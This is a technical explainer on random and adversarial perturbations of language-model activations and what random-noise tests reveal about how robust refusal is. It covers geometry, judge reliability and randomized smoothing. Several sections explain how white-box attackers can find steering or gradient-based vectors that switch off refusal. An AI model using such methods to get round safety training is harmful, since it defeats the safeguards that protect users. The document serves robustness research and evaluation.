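# Random and adversarial perturbations of language model activations

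## What is perturbed, and what is being asked

A language model processes text through many intermediate vectors, called activations. Anyone who runs a model on their own machine can change these vectors while it computes. Researchers routinely do this to learn what a vector represents or to change the model's behaviour without retraining it. Some changes are random noise, while others are vectors found by searching for a particular effect. Models with safety training tend to keep refusing harmful requests under random noise, but they often stop refusing under a vector chosen for that purpose. How much we can infer about the second case from the first depends partly on geometry and partly on who can change a model's activations.

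### The residual stream

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a starting vector, called an embedding, for each one. Each token's vector then passes through a stack of layers, a few dozen in a mid-sized model. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network, which works on each token separately. Both add their output to the token's vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this running total, the residual stream, as the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. The residual stream has hundreds of dimensions per token in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. It has 4,096 in Llama-3-8B, a Meta model that many activation studies use. After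 the last layer, one more matrix converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token. The model picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

Write x for the vector that enters a layer and F(x) for what the layer adds, so that x + F(x) leaves it. Now add a perturbation δ just before the layer. What leaves is x + δ + F(x + δ), and the difference from the undisturbed run is

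δ + [F(x + δ) − F(x)].

The first term is the perturbation, carried forward unchanged. The bracket is the layer's reaction to it, which can amplify the perturbation, turn it into something else or partly cancel it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of cancelling even without a perturbation, where some components read part of the stream and write out its negative. This repeats at every later layer. Attention also carries the perturbation to later tokens, and if the next word changes, the model generates everything after it from a different text. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*, added noise at every generation step and found that the model's output probabilities moved steadily further from those of the clean run as the answer grew longer.

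The formula omits layer normalisation, which real transformer blocks include, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes of a very similar formula. Layer normalisation rescales the vector to a standard size before the layer uses it, so adding a long perturbation shrinks the part of the vector that came from the text.

### How large is a perturbation?

The usual measure of a perturbation's size is its L2 norm, or ordinary length, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Work on image classifiers often limits the largest single entry instead. That limit would be a little arbitrary in the residual stream, because rotation preserves lengths and angles but can change the size of individual entries, and Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space, along with the matrices that act on it, without changing what the model does.

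The length of a perturbation means little on its own, because activations differ so much in length. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (Bosco and Srinivasan, 2026) compared the residual stream with the output that a single layer adds to it. The stream was 27.9 times as long as that output in Mistral-7B and 7.8 times as long in Falcon-Mamba, a model that has a residual stream but no attention. A perturbation as long as the layer's output would therefore be under 4% of the stream's length in Mistral-7B and about 13% in Falcon-Mamba. The relative norm accounts for this difference by dividing the length of the perturbation by the typical length of the activation it is added to. *The Rogue Scalpel* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) used relative norms from 0.75 to 2, so even its weakest perturbations were three quarters as long as a typical activation.

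The cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how closely their directions match. It is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. Adding a perturbation of relative norm r at right angles to an activation rotates the activation by an angle whose tangent is r. The angle is under 6 degrees for r = 0.1, 45 degrees for r = 1 and 63 degrees for r = 2. For r = 2, normalisation then reduces the component along the original activation to about 45% of its former size.

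Perturbations of equal length can also differ in dose. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) measures dose by how far a perturbation shifts the model's output probabilities on neutral prompts, using the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For a small push of length c along a unit vector v, the divergence is roughly ½c²·vᵀFv, where F is now the Fisher information, a matrix that describes how sensitive the output is to changes in each direction. Because vᵀFv can vary greatly between directions, *SteerCheck* adjusts each vector's length until the divergences match. Most studies match lengths instead, so perturbations they describe as "the same size" may disrupt the model by quite different amounts.

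### Refusal, and who decides that it failed

Most of these experiments measure refusal as their safety behaviour, which suits the purpose because it is close to yes-or-no. Korznikov and colleagues, for instance, give a perturbed model the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, a public test set, and count how many it answers. The share it answers is the harmful compliance rate, which papers often call the attack success rate even when there is no attacker. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, also count the harmless requests that the model wrongly refuses, because otherwise a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Refusal is only part of safety, and a vector that doesn't change it might still make a model less honest.

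When there are thousands of responses to grade, another language model, called the judge, usually reads each request and response and returns a verdict. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on getting harmful output from models. Of these, 39 used purpose-built classifiers, 35 used general models with a judging prompt, 14 searched for refusal phrases and 13 used human annotators, with some papers using more than one method. Wan and colleagues then gave identical outputs from one prompt-based attack to eight of these evaluators and got success rates from 1.9% to 7.7%. All eight rated an attack on the model's activations as more successful than the prompt-based one, by 58 to 91 percentage points. The choice of judge therefore matters a good deal for success rates of a few per cent, where results on random noise often fall, though it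 hardly matters when the effect is very large.

Researchers disagree about how far to trust any single judge. *JailbreakBench* (2024) compared several candidates before choosing its judge, and the best two agreed with human annotators more than 90% of the time. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that judges performed close to chance on the outputs of attacked models, measured against 6,642 human labels. Its sample makes judges look worse than they would across all responses, because people labelled only responses that one judge had already flagged as harmful, which excludes the plain refusals that any judge gets right. The result still means that a flagged response is weak evidence of real harm until someone has checked a sample.

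Large enough perturbations of a model's activations can reduce its output to repetition or word salad, which clever prompts do less often. Such text contains no refusal, so a search for refusal phrases counts it as a successful attack. Korznikov and colleagues instead instruct their judge to label all incoherent text safe. That is sensible if the aim is a lower bound on harm, but the measured success rate then falls again at the largest perturbations, and a broken model gets the same score as one that refused. Neither convention suits a question about robustness, because a model that produces incoherent text has neither complied with the request nor refused it. Li and colleagues have their judge sort answers into safe, jailbroken and non-comprehensible, which at least separates these cases.

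The error can be very large in a single condition. When Bosco and Srinivasan amplified a direction that was supposed to make Falcon-Mamba refuse more, the model produced incoherent text, and their judge scored it as a 100% attack success rate. But in a sample across their experiments, human raters found only 4 of 67 flagged answers incoherent, so readable text that the judge mislabels may be the larger problem. In one control, where they removed a random direction from a model, the judge labeled 32.3% of answers harmful and human raters labeled 5.9% harmful, though the human figure comes from only 17 answers.

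### Random and optimised perturbations

A random perturbation is drawn from a fixed distribution and used without first checking its effect on the model. Korznikov and colleagues draw every entry from a normal distribution and rescale the vector to a chosen length, which makes all directions equally likely. An optimised, or adversarial, perturbation is chosen to cause a particular failure, using gradients, trial and error or knowledge of the model.

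The first definition requires that perturbations be chosen without looking at their effects. If someone draws a thousand random vectors and keeps the few that break refusal, those few are optimised, even though they came from the same distribution as the rest. Milder forms of this selection are easy to miss. For example, one of the rates that Gu and colleagues report for random noise counts a request as broken if noise at any layer broke it. A 28-layer model therefore gets 28 chances to fail, so the rate mixes the effect of noise with that of a small search.

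Gradients make the search efficient. Suppose a number L measures how far the model is from the failure an attacker wants, such as how improbable the model finds the opening words of a compliant answer. The gradient g of L with respect to an activation is a vector with one entry per dimension, and each entry is the rate at which L changes as the corresponding entry of the activation increases. The backpropagation algorithm computes all 4,096 entries together, using a few times as much computation as running the model once. For a small perturbation δ, the change in L is approximately g·δ, which equals ‖g‖‖δ‖cos θ, where θ is the angle between g and δ. Among perturbations of the same length, L falls fastest when δ points directly opposite g, and a random δ is unlikely to point that way.

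Computing g requires white-box access, which means being able to read the model's weights and activations and run gradients through them. Researchers usually test defences under white-box access because it permits the strongest attacks, as *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) explains. Whether a real attacker has this access is part of the threat model, the statement of what an attacker wants, can see and can change. The US standards agency NIST (2025) similarly classifies attacks on machine learning by goals, capabilities and knowledge. Threat models in this field differ widely. The attacker in Gu and colleagues' paper inserts a vector at a chosen layer while the model is writing. In Bosco and Srinivasan's paper, the attacker controls the prompt and may tailor it to the defence, but cannot change the weights. This second attacker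 can produce only activations that result from some piece of text.

### Three readings of "robust"

The inference to examine runs: random perturbations rarely change safety behaviour, so the behaviour is robust. Its premise is about frequency. What the conclusion says depends on the word "robust". Take one model, one harmful request and one layer, and call a perturbation bad if adding it turns the refusal into a harmful answer. The conclusion could then be any of these:

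1. A perturbation that arises by accident, from some given kind of noise, is very unlikely to be bad.
2. No perturbation up to the length used in the experiment is bad.
3. No perturbation that an attacker with a given kind of access can both find and bring about is bad.

The premise directly supports (1) if the accidents resemble the noise in the experiment, but it does not imply (2). If (2) is true, then noise of that length is harmless, but the reverse does not follow, because harmful perturbations may exist but be rare. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) considers a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding even one failure, so they would almost certainly not distinguish this system from one that never fails. An attacker who can compute gradients can search for failures directly instead of sampling at random. *Adversarial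 Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) argues more generally that a test with a fixed adversary is informative only to the extent that the adversary would find failures if they existed, and random noise is about as weak an adversary as one can devise.

Claims (2) and (3) also do not imply each other. An attacker who has downloaded the weights can use a perturbation of any length, and so could succeed even if (2) is true. If (2) is false because a bad vector exists, (3) may still be true, since an attacker limited to text input may have no way to produce that vector. A worst-case number at a given length settles neither case without a description of the attacker.

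Inferring (2) from (1) looks like an elementary mistake, but it is an easy one to make because of where the random results come from. Much of the evidence comes from work on steering, in which researchers add a fixed vector to the activations to change some behaviour. If the behaviour changes, a sceptic can reply that any vector of the same length would have done the same. The standard answer, as Luo and colleagues describe it, is to repeat the experiment with random vectors of equal length. If those have little effect, researchers attribute the change to the steering vector's direction. The null result was meant only to rule out a rival explanation, but out of context it reads like a safety finding, because the model still refused after a perturbation of that size.

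Random perturbations are limited even as a control. *SteerCheck* notes that random draws in a high-dimensional space cover only directions nearly at right angles to the vector under study. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a steering study with a single random direction as its control, found that this direction shifted behaviour by 7 to 8 percentage points at the highest strengths, and warns that one such direction does not characterise the others. The null result also should not be treated as evidence for (2), because the steering vector in these experiments is itself a perturbation of the same length as the random ones. Wherever it switched refusal off and they did not, it is a counterexample to (2).

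## How random and worst-case perturbations are related in high dimensions

The gap between steering vectors and random vectors of the same length appears even in a classifier with a flat boundary between two answers, where it grows with the square root of the number of dimensions. It therefore doesn't depend on anything specific to refusal or to neural networks.

### A flat boundary

Suppose that a single score f decides whether a model refuses: it refuses when f is positive and complies when f is negative. Suppose also that the score is a linear function of the activation x at some layer,

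f(x) = w·x + b,

where w is a fixed vector with d entries and b is a number. The activations with f = 0 then form a flat boundary at right angles to w. The gradient of this score is w everywhere, so the shortest perturbation that reaches the boundary points straight against w and has length

r = |f(x)| / ‖w‖.

A push at an angle θ to this shortest one must be 1/cos θ times as long to reach the boundary, if it can reach it at all.

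If we rotate the axes so that w lies along the first one, lengths and angles don't change, and the cosine between w and a random direction is the first entry of a random vector of length 1. The squares of this vector's d entries add up to 1 and, by symmetry, have the same average, so each averages 1/d. The cosine is therefore typically about 1/√d in size, and a random perturbation has to be about √d times as long as the worst-case one. In Llama-3-8B, where d = 4,096, the typical cosine is about 1/64, or 0.016, so a typical random vector makes an angle of about 89 degrees with w and has to be about 64 times as long as the worst-case perturbation.

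The factor varies widely between random directions. Half of them point away from the boundary, so no perturbation along them reaches it, however large. Among the other half, the median factor is 95, with one direction in twenty below 33 and one in twenty above 1,000.

An experimenter usually fixes a length L and counts how many random draws cross the boundary. In high dimensions the cosine is very nearly normally distributed, so the share that cross is about Φ(−√d·r/L), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. With d = 4,096, the share is 16% at L = 64r, 0.07% at L = 20r, and less than one in ten billion at L = 10r. If the worst-case vector has a relative norm of 0.05, random noise as long as the activation itself has L = 20r and would break refusal in about 7 of every 10,000 draws. Noise half as long would break it in fewer than one in ten billion.

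In these formulas, d is the number of independent entries in the noise. If we add independent noise at each of 100 token positions, the perturbation has 409,600 entries, and the factor becomes 640 when both lengths are measured over all positions. A single vector repeated at every position still has only 4,096 independent entries.

### Attackers who control some of the directions

Suppose now that an attacker can choose freely, but only among combinations of m random directions. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, call this the semi-random regime. The best direction available is the projection of w onto the subspace that the m directions span. By the same symmetry argument, the projection keeps about m/d of the squared length of w, so the shortest failing perturbation has length

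r√(d/m).

With m = 1 this is the random case, and with m = d it is the worst case. Because of the square root, an attacker limited to a random 1% of the dimensions, or 41 out of 4,096, needs a perturbation only about 10 times the worst-case length. The theorem also includes constants that bound how much the length for a particular random subspace can differ from this estimate. These constants are close to 1 when m is 250 or more, but for a single direction the bounds are so loose that the normal approximation above is more informative.

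A combination of many random vectors can come much closer to the worst-case direction than the best single one. Among N independent draws, the expected largest cosine with the worst-case direction is the expected maximum of N standard normal variables, divided by √d. For N = 1,000 and d = 4,096, that is 3.24/64, or about 0.05. It grows only like √(2 ln N/d), so a million draws raise it to about 0.08 and a billion still leave it below 0.1. The chance that one draw has a cosine of 0.5 or more is below one in 10^250. The best combination of the same 1,000 vectors has a cosine of √(1,000/4,096), which is 0.49.

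| What the attacker does (d = 4,096) | Cosine with the worst-case direction | Length needed, in multiples of r |
|---|---|---|
| Uses one random vector | about 0.016 | about 64 |
| Keeps the best of 1,000 random vectors | about 0.05 | about 20 |
| Uses the best combination of 41 random vectors | about 0.10 | about 10 |
| Uses the best combination of 1,000 random vectors | about 0.49 | about 2 |
| Follows the gradient | 1 | 1 |

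That combination isn't hard to find if the score f is linear. Each random vector v changes f by w·v, so the attacker needs only one measurement per vector. A thousand random trials can therefore provide most of what an attack needs if the experimenter also records a number, such as the probability of refusing. With only a record of whether the model refused, the same trials can be a weak test of robustness. Methods that select or average random steering vectors rely on the same arithmetic.

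Attacks on image classifiers work in much the same way. *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) describes attacks that can't compute gradients, so they estimate them from small differences in the output. The SimBA attack changes as few as 1,665 random coordinates of an image with about 150,000 and succeeds more than 98.6% of the time. That is roughly 1% of the dimensions, so under the flat model the perturbation would need to be about ten times the worst-case length, which is still small for most images.

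In *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023) tested the scaling more systematically. They confined an attack to random m-dimensional subspaces of the d-dimensional input and measured its success on three image datasets. The attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated gradient steps on a perturbation and shrinks it back to a permitted size after each one. With an L2 limit ε, the success rate depended on ε and m almost entirely through the quantity ε√(m/d), as the flat model predicts. With a limit on the perturbation's largest single entry, it depended on ε·m/d instead, so the square root is specific to the L2 norm. Some standard step sizes left the perturbation well short of its permitted length, which made the classifier look more robust than it was until Godfrey and colleagues corrected them.

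### Curved boundaries

No real model has a perfectly flat boundary, so the important part of Fawzi and colleagues' paper is its theorem for curved ones. To measure curvature, they find the largest ball that touches the boundary at a given point while staying entirely on one side, do the same on the other side, and keep the smaller ball. They repeat this at every point of the boundary, and the curvature κ is 1 divided by the smallest radius they find. Balls of any size fit against a flat boundary, so its κ is 0.

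The theorem requires that

κ·r ≤ (0.2/ζ)·(m/d),

where ζ is a constant that approaches 1 as m grows. If this holds, then with high probability the shortest failing perturbation in a random m-dimensional subspace is still about √(d/m) times as long as r. More exactly, the ratio lies between 0.875 and 1.45 times √(d/m), up to the constants from the flat case.

A rough calculation shows why the condition involves d/m and not its square root. A perturbation in a single random direction has to travel about √d·r to advance a distance r towards the boundary, and almost all of that travel is sideways. Over a sideways distance s, a boundary with curvature κ departs from its tangent plane by about κs²/2. With s = √d·r, the departure is κdr²/2, which is small compared with r only if κr is well below 1/d. A boundary can therefore be nearly flat over the distance r that a worst-case perturbation travels,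 but strongly curved over the distance that random noise travels, which is 64 times as far when d = 4096.

The condition is very demanding for a single direction. At d = 4,096, with the constants that Fawzi and colleagues plot, the balls need a radius of more than 20 million times r. Even for m = 41, they need a radius of around 1,000r. But the condition is only a sufficient one, and the rule seems to hold for image classifiers anyway. On four networks, with 1,000 images each, the distance measured in random subspaces with between a hundredth and a quarter of the dimensions averaged 1.00 to 1.10 times the predicted √(d/m)·r. Two-dimensional slices through the boundaries looked nearly flat, except where regions belonging to three classes met. Slices can miss curvature in other directions, so they support the assumption but don't establish it.

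The amount of random noise needed to cross a boundary also depends on which way the boundary curves. If it curves away from the activation, the noise may need to be much longer than √d·r, or may never reach the boundary. If it curves around the activation, shorter noise is enough. In the extreme case where the model refuses only inside a ball of radius r around the activation, a perturbation of length r in any direction reaches the boundary, so random noise needs to be no longer than the worst-case perturbation.

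If the worst-case perturbation of a language model's activation has a relative norm of 0.05, a random perturbation of 64r has a relative norm of 3.2. Layer normalisation would then shrink the original activation to about 30% of its former size, and the output may well become incoherent before the model gets near a compliant answer. The √d factor therefore helps predict how little effect moderate random noise will have, but it is a poor guide to the effect of noise long enough to reach the flat boundary. It also assumes that both the noise and the model treat all directions alike, and real activations depart from this considerably.

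### What a clean record rules out

Suppose a researcher adds Gaussian noise, with standard deviation σ in every entry, to the same activation 1,000 times, and the model refuses every time. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^1000. Setting that equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003.

So the researcher can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. (A common shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of trials.)

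Converting the failure rate into a distance requires an assumption about the shape of the failing region. If the region is a half-space, meaning everything beyond a flat boundary at distance D, then only the noise component perpendicular to the boundary matters. That component is normal with standard deviation σ, so the failure rate is Φ(−D/σ), and a rate below 0.3% implies that D is at least about 2.75σ.

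The noise has length σ√4,096, or 64σ. If the noise in the experiment was as long as the activation, observing no failures rules out failing perturbations only up to a relative norm of about 0.043, or 1/23 of the noise's length. Even this bound relies on an assumption that favours the researcher.

More trials help very little. A million draws without a failure raise the minimum distance to about 4.5σ, or 7% of the noise's length. Raising it to 10σ, which is still only 16% of that length, would take about 4 × 10^23 draws. Splitting the trials across prompts weakens the bound for each prompt, because the 0.3% then bounds only the average failure rate over the prompts. With 100 prompts and 10 draws on each, the bound for any one prompt is 26%. Under the half-space assumption, that prompt's boundary is at least 0.65σ away, or 1% of the noise's length.

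Even these small distances depend on the half-space assumption, because nearly all Gaussian noise in high dimensions has almost the same length. For d = 4,096, the length averages 64σ with a standard deviation of only 0.7σ, so the draws lie close to a thin shell around the activation. The chance that a single draw is shorter than 32σ is below one in 10^500. If the model complied under every perturbation between 1σ and 32σ long, the researcher's thousand trials would almost certainly have given the same results.

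That example is contrived, and anyone who repeated the test at several noise strengths would catch it. A gently curved region is harder to find. Suppose the failing region is a ball of radius 100σ whose nearest point is 1σ from the activation. The ball is wider than the whole shell of noise, and its surface curves only slightly. Even so, a draw of length 64σ lands inside only if its component towards the centre of the ball exceeds about 21σ, and the typical size of that component is σ. Even at the most favourable noise strength, where draws are around 14σ long, only one draw in roughly 10^19 would hit the ball. An attacker with a gradient that pointed towards the ball would need a perturbation barely longer than σ.

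Observing no failures under isotropic noise gives no lower bound on the distance to the nearest failure unless something else is known about the boundary. The measurements on image classifiers are some evidence that boundaries are often flat enough for the half-space estimate to be roughly right. Applying the estimate to refusal in a language model would require separate evidence.

### What failures in noise imply

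The inference from random to worst-case perturbations is stronger than the reverse. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) use the fact that image classifiers make some errors on noisy images to work out how close the nearest errors must be. They give one distance from the clean image and another from its noisy copies, and the two are easy to confuse.

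The half-space model also gives an estimate for the clean image. If a share μ of noisy copies fails, the nearest error is at distance −σΦ⁻¹(μ), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, this distance is 0.23. A small colour image from the CIFAR-10 dataset has 3,072 dimensions, so the noise has a length of about 5.5. The nearest error is therefore more than 20 times closer to the clean image than a typical noisy copy is. The accuracy of this estimate depends on the boundary being close to flat.

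The bound for noisy copies requires no assumption about the model. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, among all sets with the same probability under Gaussian noise, a half-space gains the least probability when enlarged to include every point within a distance ε. If the failing set has probability μ, the enlarged set therefore has probability at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + ε/σ), which reaches one half when ε = −σΦ⁻¹(μ). So if μ is below one half, the median distance from a noisy copy to its nearest failure is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ), whatever the failing set's shape.

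The formula is the same, but it now gives the distance to a failure from a noisy activation, and the inequality doesn't bound the distance from the clean one. Suppose that a model with d = 4,096 fails only when the perturbation is longer than 65.6σ, and always fails then. About 1% of Gaussian draws are that long. Most noisy activations are within 2.3σ of a failure, as the inequality requires, while the clean activation is 65.6σ from the nearest one. Failures near noisy copies don't give an attacker who starts from the clean activation a shorter route, because the noise itself is about 64σ long.

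Ford and colleagues therefore had to test the estimate for clean images by experiment. For each image, they found the noise level at which the model misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. Most images fell close to the line that a flat boundary would produce. The largest deviation came from an adversarially trained model (one trained on worst-case perturbed images), whose nearest errors were farther away than predicted.

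In two worked examples, the half-space model's predictions agree only roughly with the distances at which PGD found errors. On a CIFAR-10 image, PGD found an error at distance 0.159, where the model predicted 0.081. On an image from the larger ImageNet dataset, it found one at 0.189, where the model predicted 0.246. The CIFAR-10 figures probably contain a misprint, since the stated error rate of 0.21% would give a prediction of 0.115, while 0.081 corresponds to 2.1%. On the ImageNet image, an attack that could cause any wrong label found an error at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance. The prediction used only the noisy copies that received one particular wrong label, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other, but they show that the errors found with random noise may not be the nearest ones.

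Ford and colleagues drew 1,000 noisy copies of each image and attacked every copy. In all five models they tested, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error was close to the maximum that the isoperimetric inequality allows. Errors could therefore be much farther from noisy images only if the models made far fewer errors on such images.

A model trained to resist small adversarial perturbations can still be less robust to random noise. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, an adversarially trained model classified 78.2% of images correctly under fairly strong Gaussian noise, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary one. Earlier work had found that this model resists small changes by rounding pixel values to black or white, which makes its decision boundary far from flat. However, none of the failed image defences that Ford and colleagues re-examined improved accuracy in noise.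 A noise test would have easily revealed that these defences failed, although passing it would have been only weak evidence that they worked.

Even a small rate of refusal failures under random noise can mean that a much smaller perturbation in the worst-case direction would break refusal. If noise of relative norm 1 breaks refusal in 1% of draws, a flat boundary in 4,096 dimensions would be at a relative norm of only 0.036. This estimate is valid only if the failures are real. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of refusals as harmful, the formula gives the same short distance to a boundary that doesn't exist. The formula also assumes that a given activation always leads to the same answer, which is true only if generation is deterministic.

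### Whether dimension itself is to blame

If nearly everything in a high-dimensional space is close to every sizeable region, perhaps vulnerability to worst-case perturbations is unavoidable. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, prove a version of this for data on a sphere. Take a class that the classifier assigns to no more than half of the sphere's surface. Then a random point of that class is either already misclassified or within an angle ε of another class, with probability at least

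1 − V·√(π/8)·exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2),

where n is the dimension and V is the highest density of the class compared with an even spread over the sphere. For n = 4,096 and ε = 0.1 radians, or just under 6 degrees, the subtracted term is 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ times V. If V is modest, almost no point is safe.

The theorem gives no guarantee when V is too large. If the activations of a class fill only one part in 10^12 of the sphere, for example, V is at least 10^12 and the subtracted term exceeds 1. Shafahi and colleagues themselves argue that the distribution of the data, more than the number of dimensions, is the primary cause of vulnerability.

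In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tried to measure how much of the vulnerability in real image sets is explained by this effect, known as concentration of measure. They searched for an error region that contains a given share of the images and that as few other images as possible can enter when perturbed by the permitted amount. On CIFAR-10 they found a region that contains 14.2% of images, and 29.2% are in it or can be moved into it. A leading adversarially trained classifier had an error rate of 12.7% on unperturbed images and 53.0% under attack. Concentration therefore can't account for the difference between 29% and 53%. On MNIST the corresponding figures were 8.3% and 10.7%, a much smaller gap. Their result shows that a more robust error region exists, but a training method might still be unable to produce a classifier that has it.

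Raising the input dimension can make adversarial attacks easier even when the theorems that predict this effect don't apply. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) scaled the images in three datasets to different resolutions. The images of each class occupied a fraction of the space that shrank exponentially as the resolution rose, so bounds like Shafahi and colleagues' became vacuous. Even so, going from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400 pixels reduced the distortion needed for a 90% success rate against the most robust model available by a factor of about 6 on one dataset and more than 20 on another.

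That distortion is the mean squared change per pixel, and the higher resolution has 39 times as many pixels. The total length of the perturbation rose by a factor of roughly 1.3 to 2.6. Random noise with a fixed strength per pixel becomes 6.25 times as long over the same range, so the worst-case perturbation became shorter relative to random noise, which is consistent with the √d argument. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the geometry of the data or the architecture of the networks is responsible. We also can't infer much about wider residual streams from higher-resolution images, since a wider model is a different model, not the same input at a finer scale.

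### Turning noise into a guarantee

There is one setting in which tolerance of random noise does imply robustness to worst-case perturbations. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, replace a classifier with a vote. For each input they run the original classifier on many noisy copies, using isotropic Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, and return the most common answer. If there are two possible answers and the leading one has probability p under the noise, no perturbation shorter than

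R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can change the outcome of the vote. This holds for any classifier, with a boundary of any shape.

The proof relies on the overlap between two clouds of noise, one centred on the original input and the other on the input after an attacker shifts it by δ. Because the clouds share much of their mass, the shift can lower the winning answer's probability only by a limited amount. The probability falls most when the decision boundary is flat and perpendicular to δ, in which case it drops from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ). This value stays above one half, so the answer keeps its majority, whenever ‖δ‖ is less than R. Cohen and colleagues also prove that p alone cannot guarantee a larger radius.

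In practice, p has to be estimated by sampling. With 1,000 unanimous votes, p is at least 0.997 with 95% confidence, which gives R = 2.75σ. This matches the zero-failure calculation without assuming a half-space, but the radius applies only to the vote. A model that passes the noise test and then runs without noise has no certificate. In the example with the failing ball of radius 100σ, the original model complies at a point just over 1σ from the activation, while the vote at that point still refuses because almost all the noise samples move the activation back out of the ball.

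The guarantee also requires a lot of computation. Certifying a radius of 4σ with 99.9% confidence takes about 100,000 samples, all of which must agree. *RRISE* (2026), which proposes replacing the sampling with a trained predictor, estimates that certifying the 50,000 ImageNet test images at 100,000 samples each takes over 1,500 GPU-hours. Predicting a class without certifying a radius takes fewer samples, but with too few the vote can be too close to decide, and the procedure then abstains. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues found that it abstained on 12% of images with 100 samples and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can also cause an abstention by perturbing an input so that the vote is nearly even.

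Accuracy also falls. Ordinary classifiers aren't trained on heavily noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues added noise to their training images. Their ImageNet classifier was right on 67% of images, and provably right on 49% under any perturbation of length up to 0.5. This guarantee required the classifier to tolerate noise nearly 200 times as long as the largest of those perturbations.

Applying the method to refusal would mean adding noise to the activations at some layer every time the model answers, repeating the run many times, and refusing if most runs refuse. A classifier would have to decide which of the generated texts count as refusals. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to generated text, provided that this classifier has a bounded error rate. Such a bound may be hard to establish, given how much judges of refusal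 disagree. Seferis, Wu and colleagues also find that 100 to 1,000 times fewer samples would be enough, with little loss. The certificate would cover only the decision to refuse or comply, so the text shown to the user would need a separate check.

The radius would also be small. Noise of relative norm ρ gives a certified relative norm of ρΦ⁻¹(p)/√d. For ρ = 1 and d = 4,096, this is 0.043 if the model refuses in all of 1,000 noisy samples, and about 0.06 if it refuses in all of 100,000, at the higher confidence level. The weakest steering vectors in Korznikov and colleagues' experiments had a relative norm of 0.75. To certify a radius that large with the same noise, the failure rate would have to be below 10^−500, which no feasible amount of sampling could confirm. Stronger noise would increase the radius proportionally, but only if someone could train the model to keep answering sensibly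 under it.

Finally, a smoothing guarantee covers only changes to whatever was smoothed, which can be a model's parameters, its training data or its inputs (*Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, 2025). Smoothing one layer's activations at one token wouldn't cover an attacker who perturbs several layers, or who changes the prompt and so moves the activations by an unknown distance. Separate certificates cover prompt changes up to a certain number of tokens. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025), a smoothed detector of harmful requests built on GPT-4o had an average certified radius of 2.02 tokens. All of these guarantees also assume that the defender runs the vote, and an attacker with a copy of the weights can leave the noise out.

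## How real activations respond to different directions

Training makes directions in the residual stream very unequal, which the √d estimate does not account for. A model's activations vary far more along some directions than others, and its output depends strongly on a small set of directions and hardly at all on most of the rest. Most of the length of isotropic noise therefore lies along directions that have little effect on the output.

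### Why isotropic noise is an easy test

*Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* (Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a perturbation's effect depends on its direction. It used the Fisher information matrix K, which Luo and colleagues also use to measure dose. A small perturbation δ causes a KL divergence of about ½δᵀKδ, so the eigenvectors of K with large eigenvalues are the directions that most affect the next-token prediction. Perturbations along these directions changed the output by orders of magnitude more than equally long perturbations at right angles to them. This held at almost every layer, and the gap usually widened towards the end of the model. The effective number of sensitive directions grew with depth but stayed far below the width of the residual stream.

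Suppose, for illustration, that the stream has 4,096 dimensions and that K has 40 equal, nonzero eigenvalues and the rest are zero. On average, isotropic noise has 40/4,096 of its squared length in the 40 sensitive directions. It therefore causes about 1% of the divergence caused by a push of the same length along one of those directions, and would need to be about ten times as long to have the same effect.

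Covariance-matched noise is a harder test than isotropic noise. The experimenter computes the mean and covariance of many real activations and draws random vectors from a normal distribution that shares them, so the noise varies most in the directions where real activations vary most. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, compared the two kinds of noise in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with a 768-dimensional residual stream. Isotropic directions affected the output so much less than covariance-matched ones that Heimersheim and Mendel stopped using isotropic directions as a baseline.

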